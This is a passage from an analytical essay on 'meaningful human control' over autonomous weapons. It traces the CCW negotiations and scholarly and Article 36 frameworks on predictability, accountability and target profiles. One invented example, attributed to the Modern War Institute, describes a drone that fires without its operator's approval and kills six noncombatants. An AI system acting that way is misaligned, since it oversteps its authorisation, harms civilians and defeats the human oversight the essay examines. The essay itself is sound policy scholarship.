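States came closer to Article 36's position on the ability to intervene. One proposed edit in September 2026 would have required people to remain able to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore replied that this seemed to imply constant human control, which would be impossible in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. The December text avoided this problem by allowing a self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanism in place of an operator who can switch the weapon off. Neither 2016 paper required that a human always be able to intervene, so states did not clearly fall short of the original list.

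The draft also said that a weapon should not significantly modify its mission parameters, including through machine learning during the operation, without human intervention. This is close to Article 36's rule that a machine may not set its own military objective. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said a few hours before the adoption that it understood the clause to allow autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had authorised beforehand. Turkey added that the phrase "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and does not mean constant, direct human control at every phase.

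At the same sitting, the chair clarified the definition in a way that could reopen the problem of the individual attack. A commander who tells a weapon to find any tank in an area has chosen only a class of targets, so the weapon counts as autonomous. The chair distinguished this from a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation that the planners have identified themselves. This seems to imply that a weapon sent against such a group falls outside the definition. The effect of that exclusion would depend on how far apart the members of a formation may be. Ten fighting vehicles spread over several valleys might still belong to one formation, although Article 36 would not treat the strikes on them as a single attack.

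### Accountability

Accountability is the element that states most clearly adopted. In 2019 they agreed that it cannot be transferred to machines and that this applies throughout a weapon's life cycle, and they kept both points in December 2025. States also "must ensure" individual accountability for the use of these weapons and effective internal mechanisms to investigate possible violations. The chair listed responsibility and accountability among the contents of the adopted report.

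But several governments wanted less than this. Russia asked to delete the paragraph on investigations, which it saw as an attempt to interfere in states' internal affairs. Pakistan replied that the draft left each state free to decide how its mechanisms would work. The United States considered such mechanisms good practice and wanted "should" instead of "must". It also proposed deleting the reference to the life cycle, which it found unclear. Without that reference, the clause would do less to cover the designers and intelligence officers whom Article 36 wanted to include. On 3 September the chair reduced the paragraph to what he considered its essence.

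Turkey accepted that individuals can be criminally responsible for international crimes, but objected that it was unsettled who bears that responsibility, and "on what factual basis", when a weapon identifies, selects and engages a target without a human. In den Bosch, the chair, answered that the group had introduced traceability, predictability and reliability to address this difficulty. By the end of the week, states had dropped predictability and reliability but kept the duty to hold someone accountable.

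### Did the clauses come from Article 36?

Article 36 can show that it coined the phrase "meaningful human control", and diplomats kept using it. In September 2026 Mexico still defended explainability and the related terms as a basis for such control. Particular clauses are much harder to trace to the 2016 list.

Stop Killer Robots told the September session that the draft addressed "core components of meaningful human control", meaning the user's understanding of the weapon and limits on its operation and effects. These components fit Article 36's list well, but the clauses could have come from other sources. Accountability through a chain of command comes from the law of armed conflict. The ICRC had recommended the limits on duration and area, and in September described them as existing military practice. Britain observed that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" are common technical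 terms in national and multilateral statements on responsible use. In den Bosch named states' proposals and the group's earlier work as his sources. Article 36 may have influenced any of these sources, but the wording alone does not prove it.

### An instrument of undecided force

Nearly 130 countries had agreed to the September report, but its text was not yet public when the Netherlands announced the agreement, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The group recommended that the November Review Conference endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". Turkey had joined on the understanding that the elements created no legal obligations, and it opposed using the group's work as a basis for a binding instrument. But Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol based on the elements.

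Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, suggested fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). A clear majority initially supported a protocol by that date.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that the proposal shrank first to a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain, and later to an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At around two in the morning on 21 November, the text on the screen still included the words "negotiate" and "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions, and by half past three states had dropped both. They agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and gave the expert group until 2028 to do it.

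The American and Russian reasons overlap. The United States preferred voluntary norms, according to Jurist, while Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons. At the September preparatory meeting, Russia had said it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. It called human control important for compliance with the law, but wanted states to choose their own "specific forms and methods" of control.

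Russia's position allows almost any general statement about human control but rules out a common test of it. If each government chooses its own form of control, an assessor can at most check whether a weapon meets the owning government's standard. Under the new mandate, the group could restore predictability and reliability by 2028, or set a maximum duration for some kinds of weapon, but only if neither Russia nor the United States objects.

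## How did scholars rework the elements?

While governments argued over the wording of a possible treaty, scholars revised Article 36's list. Some changed the elements, and others changed who has to meet them or how they fit together. Several also wanted a standard that would not ban weapons that hardly anyone objected to.

### Three components from existing practice

The earliest reworking was *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015), written for the Center for a New American Security. It appeared in March 2015, a year before Article 36's four elements, so it responded to the group's 2013 requirements of information, a positive act and accountability. Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a clear definition, "meaningful human control" might become "an empty platitude".

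Horowitz and Scharre objected most to a stricter list, which ICRAC had presented to diplomats in May 2014. It required a commander to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, sufficient time to deliberate, and a means of rapidly suspending or aborting the attack. They replied that people have fought without perfect awareness of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. If nearly every weapon in history fails a standard, it is of little use for identifying what autonomy changes.

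They began instead with how people control weapons today. They looked at soldiers storming a building, air combat, bombing, naval warfare and the automatic defences that at least 30 countries own. For example, a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range may have only seconds to decide. All her information comes from sensors and computers, and a computer guides the missile after launch. They still considered her in control, because she understands the weapon and judges whether this particular shot is lawful. From such cases they derived three components:

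- operators make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons,
- they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful, and
- the weapon's design and testing, and the operators' training, ensure effective control.

| | Article 36, 2013 | Horowitz and Scharre, 2015 | Article 36, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human act | A positive act | An informed, conscious decision | Timely judgement and action |
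| Information | Target area, objectives, effects, reason for each target | Enough to ensure lawfulness | Outcome sought, technology, context of use |
| Technology | No entry | Design and testing for effective control | Predictable, reliable, transparent |
| Training | No entry | Required | No entry |
| Intervention | No entry | Not required after launch | Potential for timely intervention |
| Accountability | Required | Follows from informed decisions | Required "to a certain standard" |

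The change to the human act fixed a weakness, because pressing a "fire" button whenever a light goes on is a positive act but not a decision. Article 36 made a similar correction in 2016 by adding "judgement".

Horowitz and Scharre also proposed a standard for how much information a person needs. They preferred Article 36's "adequate" information to ICRAC's "full" awareness, and explained that information is adequate if it lets a person make an informed decision about whether the action is lawful. This standard avoids an arbitrary number, but it relies on the law, which doesn't quantify the information needed either.

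A drawback of their method is that they assumed from the start that people have meaningful control over weapons in current use, so those weapons are almost certain to meet the definition.

### A floor under the phrase

Rebecca Crootof, then at Yale Law School, doubted that longer lists would settle much. In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016), she predicted that if states adopted the three components, they would argue about "informed decisions", "sufficient information" and "proper training" instead of "meaningful".

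She thought the vagueness could be useful, because states often accept a broad principle first and work out its content later. She cited the ban on indiscriminate weapons as a precedent. Campaigners argued that the ban already covered anti-personnel mines, and the United States answered that it did not cover mines that destroy or deactivate themselves. The broad rule did not settle that dispute, so the precedent only partly supports her point.

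Crootof limited how anyone may interpret the list, without adding an element to it. She wanted the existing rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions to set a minimum level of protection, but she set no minimum amount of human control. She would reject any definition that puts human control first when doing so increases the risk to soldiers and civilians. For example, a commander might have to choose between attacking a target with a precision-guided munition and sending a bomber with a pilot. If the munition is more accurate but nobody can call it back, ICRAC's list would forbid it, even though it would probably harm fewer people. Crootof's rule would override the list in that case.

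This is a sensible safeguard against perverse results, but it is hard to apply to new weapons. A government relying on it would have to show that the less controlled weapon is safer. Armed forces have long experience with guided munitions, but for an autonomous weapon that nobody has used in a town, there may be only test results and promises. Crootof wrote only that such weapons "may" reduce the risks. Her floor also conflicts with Article 36's legal argument, which requires a person to judge each attack however well the machine performs.

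Crootof disagreed with many campaigners about accountability. A trained operator might make an informed decision to use a well-tested weapon that then unexpectedly commits what amounts to a serious violation of the law. Investigators could establish who was in control, but international criminal law requires wilful action, and nobody would have acted wilfully. Crootof proposed a separate system of international liability, which she called "war torts", to compensate victims and deter violations. If she is right, even very good technology, information and judgement will not guarantee that someone is criminally accountable.

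### Control without a single controller

Article 36 accepted that information for an attack comes from many people, but wanted it combined at a point where someone could make an informed judgement. Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who studies military targeting, thought the debate paid too little attention to how armed forces decide on attacks in practice. In *Autonomous weapons: Operationalizing meaningful human control* (2018), she wrote that abstract concepts are of little use if they ignore the operational context.

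*The human element in decisions about the use of force* (2020) depicts that context as an iceberg. Political leaders are at the bottom, with strategic, operational and tactical command above them, and the weapon is visible only at the tip. By the time the weapon is used, people have already set objectives, rules and limits. In a planned strike on a fixed target, for instance, lawyers, staff and commanders may approve the target before a pilot flies to it, so an assessor who questioned only the pilot would miss most of the human control.

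On this view, the "user" in Article 36's list becomes an organisation, whose members can supply information and judgement at different times. That fits military practice better, and decisions at each level may leave records that an assessor can inspect. But each person might do their part properly while nobody judges the attack as a whole.

The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* illustrates both sides with an invented case. A drone predicts that a vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds and asks its operators to authorise a strike. With three seconds left for the best conditions, the operator is still deliberating, and the drone fires without an answer, killing six noncombatants. The article argues that it is wrong to ask only whether the operator had control. That is fair, because somebody must earlier have designed or configured the drone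 to fire without a reply. But the operator's position still matters, because a request for approval is worthless if the drone may fire without an answer.

Control is also harder to detect when it is spread across several people and machines. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes control in a research summary as emerging from their interactions over time. Finding out whether it is present is "far from straightforward", whereas inspectors can look for a banned chemical in a weapon.

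In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a rival account of control. Their "tracking" condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Their "tracing" condition requires at least one person in the chain of design and use to understand what the system can do and recognise their own responsibility for its effects. Neither condition requires anyone to approve an attack. For example, a weapon that holds its fire because a tank has stopped beside a school might track its commander's reasons even while the commander is asleep. Article 36 could welcome that behaviour, but would still want a person to have judged the attack. Tracking would also be difficult to test, because an assessor would need to know how the weapon responds in untested situations.

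### Five levels for different uses

Daniele Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of science and technology, wanted different rules for different uses. Their 2019 paper for ICRAC, *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, moved away from the single standard that ICRAC had proposed in 2014.

They also criticised the Dutch government's "wider loop" approach, in which commanders exercise control when they plan an attack. This may work for objectives that planners already know and can map, but it works badly when a weapon searches for targets of opportunity, because the situation that justified launching it may soon change.

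They began with three jobs that a human has to do, rather than with a list of properties of good control. The human has to prevent a malfunction from harming civilians, keep someone legally accountable, and ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about people's lives. They then proposed "if-then" rules. The "if" part describes what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. The "then" part assigns one of five levels of human control, which they adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

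| Level | Division of work | Where Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A human selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| L2 | A program suggests targets and a human chooses | By default |
| L3 | A program selects and a human must approve before the attack | Planned attacks on known objectives, or places such as high seas and deserts without civilians |
| L4 | A program selects and attacks while a human can override or abort | Purely defensive systems |
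| L5 | A program selects and attacks without further human involvement | Never, unless limits of space and time are extremely tight |

States would have to agree on every exception at L3 or L4. A weapon's ability to loiter, learn or operate in a swarm would count in favour of L1 or L2, because it can make the weapon less predictable.

This resolves the case of Phalanx, the warship gun that was hard to fit under the rule about individual attacks. Phalanx qualifies for L4 because it defends against incoming missiles, so the word "attack" does not have to cover a whole engagement. Several missiles fired at a line of tanks already identified by an operator count as L1, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. But a Brimstone that searches a designated box for targets does not qualify for an exception, because the missile seems to make the targeting decision. Amoroso and Tamburrini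 add that an earlier version of Brimstone, which could only select targets by itself, did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force therefore asked for a change that would let a person select the target with a laser. This request weakens Horowitz and Scharre's starting point, because it shows that existing weapons do not always satisfy even the forces that own them.

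Amoroso and Tamburrini did not discuss the artillery shells that Article 36 used as its main example. Such a shell also searches an area after launch, so it would seem to belong at L5 and be unacceptable, unless its search area and search time are small enough for the exception. The exception requires limits on area and time that are strict enough to trace targeting decisions reliably to a human operator, but Amoroso and Tamburrini gave no figures.

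Their levels come closer to a usable pass mark than the other reworkings. A reviewer can establish from the design and trials whether a weapon waits for approval before firing. However, a level describes only the opportunity to exercise control. At L3, an operator could approve every target without looking at it.

They therefore added requirements for training and design. Operators must be able to understand the information the weapon processes and get an explanation of why it proposes a target. This is a stricter version of Article 36's transparency requirement. In 2019 they thought that deep neural networks mostly could not meet this stricter requirement, and concluded that weapons that fail it are incompatible with meaningful human control. They suggested special rules for defences that must react faster than people can, perhaps with coloured displays showing how closely an incoming object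 resembles a known projectile.

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, explained more fully why accountability depends on information. They borrowed the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's definition of control, under which a commander controls an outcome if some order of hers would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations and it would not occur without the order. To know that she has such control, she must be confident that the battlefield resembles her picture of it. In a cluttered, fast-changing place she may lack that confidence, and could plausibly deny responsibility afterwards for what the weapon did.

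Amoroso and Tamburrini also compared their proposal with the ICRC's, which had just appeared. The ICRC would prohibit certain weapons and permit the rest within limits. Their own proposal would require L1 or L2 for everything that states had not expressly exempted. If states had to agree on exemptions by consensus, as they do in Geneva, any one government could block an exemption instead of a restriction. But states would first have to accept the strict default, and the November 2026 conference gives little reason to expect that soon.

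### Five facets from many lists

Jonathan Kwik, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, thought there were too many separate lists. Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, collected statements, policy papers and academic work from 2013 to 2021 that proposed conditions for human control. He gave every source equal weight and sorted the conditions into six categories from a 2020 study by Amanda Musco Eklund. As he added sources, he merged or divided the categories until he had five "facets":

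- awareness of the weapon, its surroundings and how the two interact,
- weaponeering, which means choosing a suitable weapon and rejecting an unsuitable one,
- context control, such as limits on targets, area and time,
- predictability, and
- accountability.

He then searched the same sources for causal phrases, such as "is a function of" and "can be achieved by", to work out how the facets affect one another. This gave him a sequence that follows the military targeting process. A commander learns about the weapon and the area, decides whether to use the weapon, then sets its limits. What she knows and the limits she sets together let her predict the effects. If something goes wrong, investigators can examine each step.

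| Article 36's element | What Kwik made of it |
|---|---|
| Predictable technology | A goal that awareness and context control serve |
| Reliable technology | Something the commander must know about |
| Transparent technology | A design feature that makes awareness possible |
| Accurate information | Awareness |
| Timely judgement and action | Mainly weaponeering, based on up-to-date awareness |
| Potential for timely intervention | "Linked control", a disputed part of context control |
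| Accountability | The result of the whole process |

The most useful change is to predictability. Article 36 listed it under technology but also said that it depends on the surroundings. Kwik, following Eklund, treated it as something people achieve by understanding the weapon and restricting its use. He also listed limits on area and time separately, whereas Article 36 had discussed them only when explaining its elements.

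Combining sources worked less well for intervention. Some sources treated a live link to the weapon as essential, while others expressly denied that the law requires one. Kwik kept intervention but added a warning. A peer reviewer, whose report accompanies *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, praised him for identifying the few real controversies but found him "very reluctant to express an opinion" on them. Weighting sources equally can also mislead, because authors in this field often cite one another. A frequently repeated idea may reflect one influential paper more than independent agreement.

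Kwik was more confident than Crootof that someone could be held accountable. Kwik argued that a commander's awareness and ability to predict establish the mental element of responsibility, and that her choice of weapon and limits establishes the causal element. If she recklessly sends an unsuitable weapon into a town, she has caused the resulting violation. This argument is convincing for a reckless commander, but it does not cover Crootof's case, in which the operator did everything properly and the weapon still behaved unexpectedly.

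The framework sets out what commanders should do and in what order, but not how much is enough. Kwik left open how much transparency designers must provide and how much intelligence about the area the law requires.

### Conditions, contributions or headings?

These reworkings differ most on how the elements combine. In an invented example, a reviewer scores a weapon out of ten on each of Article 36's four elements. It gets two for technology, because nobody understands how it recognises targets, and nine for each of the others. If every element needs at least five, the weapon fails. If a total of twenty is enough, it passes with 29. If the elements are only headings for discussion, the scores inform the decision but do not determine it. A reviewer would need to know which of these rules applies.

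Article 36 supported all three readings at different points. It required sufficiency in every area, wrote that the elements work "cumulatively", and called "meaningful human control" a space for discussion. Crootof wrote that control "requires" the four elements, which is firmer than some of Article 36's 2016 wording.

Other scholars said more clearly whether every element was required. Horowitz and Scharre called their three components "essential". Amoroso and Tamburrini wanted their three human roles to be "jointly and invariably fulfilled", although the level of control could vary. Kwik wrote that a commander who understands a weapon poorly can compensate by restricting its use much more tightly. But he also required her to complete the awareness stage before choosing a weapon, and cited his own earlier argument that a lack of transparency can by itself make lawful use impossible. His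 method could not resolve this tension because he accepted both statements that a condition was "necessary for" control and statements that it would only "contribute to" it.

Work from 2026 has not settled what role technology plays in meaningful control. Sari argues that good technology could replace some human judgement, while the ICRC still treats predictable and explainable technology as essential to meaningful control.

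The elements probably play different roles. Information seems necessary, because a commander who knows nothing about an area cannot judge an attack there, however good the weapon is. Human judgement is also necessary, at least on Article 36's reading of the law. The ability to intervene contributes to control but cannot always be necessary, because an ordinary artillery shell, which cannot be recalled once fired, would then fail the test. Transparency is harder to classify because its importance seems to depend on where the weapon is used. If a weapon reliably stays within a small area of sea where the enemy warship is the only vessel, a commander may be able to predict what it will hit without knowing how it recognises ships. She could not do so in a busy port. A reviewer could therefore accept an opaque weapon by limiting it to a smaller area and a shorter time than a weapon its users understand,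 but could not accept better technology as a substitute for the commander's knowledge of the area.

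## What did Article 36 do with its own list after 2016?

In November 2017 Article 36 turned its four elements into questions that governments could ask when they review a new weapon. From 2019 it worked mainly on treaty rules, and added a ban on targeting people that applies however much control the user has. By 2025 it put more weight on the user's understanding of the weapon, and no longer saw much need for separate rules on accountability.

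### Questions for weapon reviewers

In 2017 some governments wanted a new legal duty to keep weapons under human control, while others thought national weapon reviews would be enough. Article 36 tried to combine the two approaches in a discussion paper for that November's meeting of the Geneva expert group. The paper proposed that states accept a duty to ensure meaningful human control and that each country's reviewers check new weapons against it. It grouped questions to guide the reviewers under the four elements.

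Article 36 insisted on the duty because reviewers compare a weapon with existing law. It argued that without a specific duty, nobody could require them to ask about human control. A government could still use the questions voluntarily, but the paper gave no example of a government that had done so.

Article 36 said reviewers would need the weapon's design purpose and technical specifications, and performance data from tests in "sufficiently realistic conditions". They would also have to look at the operational and accountability structures around the weapon. The same missile might therefore pass review only in an army that limits where its crews may fire it.

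Some changes to an existing weapon would require a new review. If a pilot controls an armed drone directly, and engineers then connect it to a separate computer that controls when it fires, reviewers would have to examine the whole system again, even though the aircraft looks the same. A software update could change human control just as much.

### The questions applied to one munition

In an invented example, a crew launches a munition towards an area of 50 square kilometres, where it circles for up to two hours and searches for the heat pattern of vehicle engines. It dives on the first match and explodes. An operator can watch through its sensor and call off the attack, unless the enemy jams the radio link. If the munition finds nothing, it destroys itself.

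The table's second column condenses Article 36's questions, and the remaining columns apply them to this munition. Article 36 itself did not apply them to any weapon.

| Element | Question | What would answer it | Who holds the evidence | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Do the parts that find and strike targets perform as designed? | Failure rates in trials | Manufacturer, test range | Perhaps in the buyer's specification, but not in the paper |
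| Technology | Is it clear how the weapon classes an object as a target? | A description of the heat pattern and how engineers built it | Manufacturer | None |
| Information | Which military objects match the profile, and which other objects or people? | Trials with tanks, lorries, buses and tractors | Test range | None |
| Information | What makes the matching less reliable? | The same trials in hot weather, in rain and among buildings | Test range, if it has run them | None |
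| Information | Is the area small enough for a commander to evaluate each possible strike? | What surveillance can show of 50 square kilometres | Commander's staff | None |
| Information | Is the time short enough, or could circumstances change? | How much traffic changes in two hours | Intelligence staff | None |
| Information | Do users understand the warhead's effects, given that they can't know where it will explode? | Measurements of blast and fragments | Manufacturer, test range | None |
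| Timely action | How long can it operate, and how many times can it strike? | Two hours, one strike | Manufacturer | None |
| Timely action | Does it report enough for a commander to judge whether it should continue? | Trials in which operators decide from its sensor pictures | Test range, operators' unit | None |
| Timely action | Can the commander switch it off or change its settings? | A test of the link, with and without jamming | Test range | A yes or no, but "no" is not a fail |
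| Accountability | Do the weapon and its procedures allow for command responsibility? | Orders, launch records, chain of command | Armed forces | Existing criminal law, but no test for a reviewer |
| Accountability | Who answers for the weapon's technical performance? | Contracts, maintenance records, internal rules | Defence ministry, manufacturer | None |

A reviewer could get many of the technical answers from the manufacturer and the test range. Area and time are harder to assess because nobody knows during the review where a crew will launch the munition. The reviewer can judge only whether a commander could know enough in the kind of place where the army expects to fight. The title of Article 36's paper refers to the "capacity" for meaningful human control, and passing the review would show only that control is possible.

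Suppose that in trials the munition accepts 95 of 100 armoured vehicles as targets, but also 40 of 100 lorries. Three reviewers could reach different decisions and all say that they had followed the paper. One might reject the munition, another might approve it only for deserts, with a smaller area and a ten-minute limit, and a third might approve it unchanged because an operator can call off the attack.

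Article 36 admitted that its framework "does not indicate clear lines" between sufficient and insufficient control. It wanted reviewers to be able to deal with technologies not yet designed and to take account of different surroundings. That is a fair reason not to write a ten-minute limit into a treaty, but a weaker one for leaving out a worked example, which could have shown reviewers how to weigh an error rate against a search area.

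The paper therefore names the evidence but only part of the method, since it calls for realistic tests without describing any. It sets no standards for passing, and states have not set any since. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS includes none of Article 36's questions, and it lists legal reviews among things states should do "in addition to their legal obligations". Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objected to that phrase because many states are already legally obliged to conduct reviews.

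### Rules about target profiles

In an August 2019 paper on target profiles for Article 36, Moyes started again from the technology. He distinguished between applying force to a "where and when" and applying it to a "what". A commander who fires an ordinary shell chooses a place and a time because she believes the target will be there. With the invented munition, she chooses a kind of object, and the sensor's data determine where and when the munition strikes.

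Moyes thought all the main problems came from this difference. Somebody has to turn the idea of a target into sensor data, which never match the idea exactly, and the commander has to manage an attack without knowing where the force will fall. Both problems can arise without advanced software. A landmine has a target profile too, so he saw no need for the distinction some governments drew between "automatic" and "autonomous" weapons.

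He then suggested types of rule that states could adopt, including

- a ban on target profiles that represent people,
- a ban on profiles that change or develop while the weapon is in use,
- a ban on using a weapon where civilian and military objects that match its profile are intermingled, or a requirement to keep civilians out,
- a duty on users to understand the profile, including which civilian objects match it, and
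- duties to control the area, duration and number of strikes, and to make the legal judgement close enough in time to the attack.

Some of these would be easier to check than the 2016 elements. For example, a reviewer could check the software to see whether a profile can change after launch. The rule on intermingling would also settle a case that the 2017 questions left open. Because lorries match the invented munition's profile, the rule would prohibit using the munition on a road with both tanks and civilian lorries, and no reviewer would have to decide whether 40 in 100 is too many. But states would still have to define "intermingled". If one civilian lorry in 50 square kilometres is enough, the rule would come close to banning the use of such weapons anywhere people live.

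The duties on area, duration and number of strikes were no more precise than before. Moyes wanted commanders to control all three in order to meet their legal obligations, so the amount of control required depends on existing law.

An example in his notes shows why he wanted users to understand what matches a profile in practice. In 2001, researchers at Loughborough University, working for the British organisation Landmine Action, found with a simple experiment that a skipping child can easily exert more than the 150 kilograms that set off an anti-vehicle mine. A soldier could know the mine's trigger pressure exactly and still wrongly believe it was safe for pedestrians.

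Moyes ended with questions for states, such as whether they would accept a profile built by machine learning if the commander did not know which physical characteristics it matched. Many governments said existing law was sufficient, but he doubted they agreed on what it required, and such questions would reveal disagreements.

### A ban that does not depend on control

The ban on targeting people was the largest addition to Article 36's proposals. Maya Brehm set out the reasons in *Targeting people*, a policy note for Article 36 in November 2019. One reason, which the ICRC also gave later, is that sensors are poor at identifying who may lawfully be attacked. A camera may detect a rifle, for example, but the person holding it is not necessarily a lawful target.

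Brehm argued that clearing civilians from an area before using such weapons, as their supporters might suggest, would mean that anyone who remained was expected to show that they were not a target, although the law puts the burden on the attacker. She also rejected the promise of better software, because it treats moral and legal judgement as a calculation.

Brehm's most basic objection was that the weapon would kill a person because data matched a profile, without any human having considered that individual at the time. She thought this failed to respect the person's dignity, even if the software never made a mistake. She pointed out that states had already restricted other weapons, including blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines, specifically to protect people.

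This argument is hard to confine to weapons that target people. A munition that matches the heat of a tank's engine also kills the crew, and nobody has considered them as individuals either. Moyes had acknowledged in August that objecting to profiles of people was different from objecting to every weapon that harms people. Limiting the ban to weapons that target people keeps it workable, but it gives the dignity of tank crews less protection than that of infantry.

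In October 2019, the German army suggested that a ban on certain lethal anti-personnel systems would prevent the undesirable weapons. Brehm answered that the ban would not be enough, because many of the same concerns apply to weapons aimed at objects, though their use might be justifiable in limited circumstances that nobody had yet defined.

Article 36 combined the ban with rules on control in a later leaflet, *Regulating Autonomy in Weapons Systems*. The proposal covers every weapon that applies force by processing sensor inputs. It would prohibit weapons that target people, and weapons that nobody can effectively control because they set their own goals, can change the conditions under which they apply force, or work in ways that nobody can explain. The remaining weapons would be lawful if users controlled where they are used, for how long and against what.

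The leaflet sorts some real weapons this way. The ban on targeting people would cover the Super aEgis II, a sentry gun, in its automatic mode. Article 36 would allow Phalanx and a Brimstone that searches a set area for targets, but only under the duties on design and use.

Transparency became a much stricter requirement as a result. In 2016 Article 36 had written that opaque technology makes control "more difficult", whereas the leaflet would prohibit weapons whose functioning cannot be explained. It gives weapons with target profiles built through machine learning as an example of a "black box". It also mentions human approval, but does not make clear whether approval would make a learned profile acceptable or only one that changes during use. On the strict reading, the invented munition would be lawful only if engineers had specified its heat pattern themselves. A reviewer could check that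 easily, but would have to reject a learned profile even if it mistook far fewer lorries for tanks than the engineers' version did.

### The campaign's three groups

Article 36 was a founding member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which published a treaty proposal in November 2019. Bonnie Docherty, of Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, explained the proposal for the campaign in *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2020). She wrote that the components of control came from international discussions and expert publications, so they were not just Article 36's list reordered.

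The campaign sorted the components into three groups:

- decision-making, which covers the operator's understanding of the surroundings and the weapon, and enough time to deliberate,
- technology, which covers predictability, reliability, reports back to the operator and the ability to intervene after activation, and
- operation, which covers limits on when and where the weapon can operate and what it can target.

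The campaign put limits on area and time in their own group, because such limits make the information behind an attack less likely to go out of date. It also moved the ability to intervene from the human action group to the technology group. That makes sense for a reviewer, who can test whether a weapon has a stop function, but someone still has to be watching when the function is needed.

The components do not include accountability. Docherty described control as something the law has required before it holds a person accountable, so accountability would follow from control. Transparency is not a separate component either, although operators must understand the weapon and the proposed treaty would ban weapons too complex for users to understand.

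The campaign also changed what people have to control. Moyes had still tied his rules of August 2019 to "an attack", but the campaign's general obligation was to maintain meaningful human control over "the use of force", which Docherty explained would also cover the police. The drawback is that this obligation leaves out Article 36's requirement for a separate legal judgement on each attack.

Docherty wrote that a treaty could set "minimum standards for predictability and reliability", but she proposed no figures. She also wrote that the treaty could limit area and time "in addition, or alternatively", so states might choose the limits instead of the standards.

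She did apply the idea to existing weapons, and thought that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets, seemed to be under meaningful human control. Her reasons were that both operate within tight parameters in relatively controlled surroundings, target munitions and let a human override the system. These reasons are sensible, but they do not show how much looser the parameters could be before she would change her mind.

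### What the user understands

In 2024 the Geneva expert group began work on its rolling text, a draft from the chair. Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* welcomed much of it, including the limits on targets, duration and area. The main omission it identified on control was a general requirement that users have "a sufficient functional understanding" of the weapon and of the place where they use it. Users would have to know what will trigger the weapon, but not how every line of its code works.

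The draft required training and instructions for operators, but Article 36 saw these as only one part of such an understanding. A crew can attend a course and still not know that lorries match the profile. Testing was another part, and Article 36 wanted it to relate to concrete circumstances of use. Elizabeth Minor, an adviser to the organisation, told the expert group that the requirement would shape design and training, according to Article 36's *No reason to delay negotiations* (2024).

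The following February, in *Key comments on the current CCW GGE 'rolling text' on autonomous weapons*, Minor and Moyes (2025) identified two major omissions in the draft. It still lacked a clear requirement for users to understand the weapon and its potential effects in the context of use, and it did not seriously address weapons that target people. They wanted the section on development rewritten to require developers to produce weapons that users can understand.

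In 2016 Article 36 listed predictable, reliable and transparent technology alongside the user's information. In 2024 it wrote that users need predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable systems in order to understand them. This made technology largely a means to the user's understanding, much as it was in Kwik's 2022 framework. The later version is better, because even a perfectly transparent weapon gives little control to a soldier who has never learnt how it works.

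States partly addressed the complaint in the December 2025 draft. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed the draft's paragraph on interfaces, instructions and training, and called users' functional understanding "a key component of meaningful human control". In September, however, the chair weakened the main requirement from actual understanding to only requiring that understanding be possible.

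The role of accountability shrank further. Minor and Moyes wrote that meaningful human control ensures accountability, and suggested moving some of the draft's provisions on it into other sections. The reason given in the 2024 comments is that it is fair to hold users responsible only if they could control what the weapon did. This avoids the circularity in the 2016 list. But "ensures" is too strong, because a commander who had complete control over an unlawful attack may still go unpunished if nobody investigates. The 2017 question about who is accountable for a weapon's technical performance also needs a separate answer, since a user's control over an attack does not show whether the manufacturer did its job.

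In September 2025, 42 states declared the draft ready for formal negotiations. In *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, Article 36 supported them and criticised Britain for not joining, even though the draft lacked a ban on weapons that target people. Article 36 considered that ban critical for protecting civilians but thought states were unlikely to add it soon.

### Targets that a computer recommends

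All these proposals concern weapons that select and strike targets themselves. Armed forces also use AI systems that only recommend targets and leave the decision to a person, so these systems fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. In August 2024 Article 36 told the expert group that such systems were reportedly already contributing to serious civilian harm. It challenged governments that promoted "responsible use" of military AI to state their criteria.

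Guyot and Moyes (2026), in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, went further that March. On behalf of Article 36 they called on states to stop using AI systems as a basis for target recommendations until international rules are in place. Article 36 wanted the rules to

- prevent AI from being the primary basis for life and death decisions,
- let people refuse the use of their personal data in these systems,
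- require traceability, and
- make states disclose which AI targeting functions they use and any harm that results.

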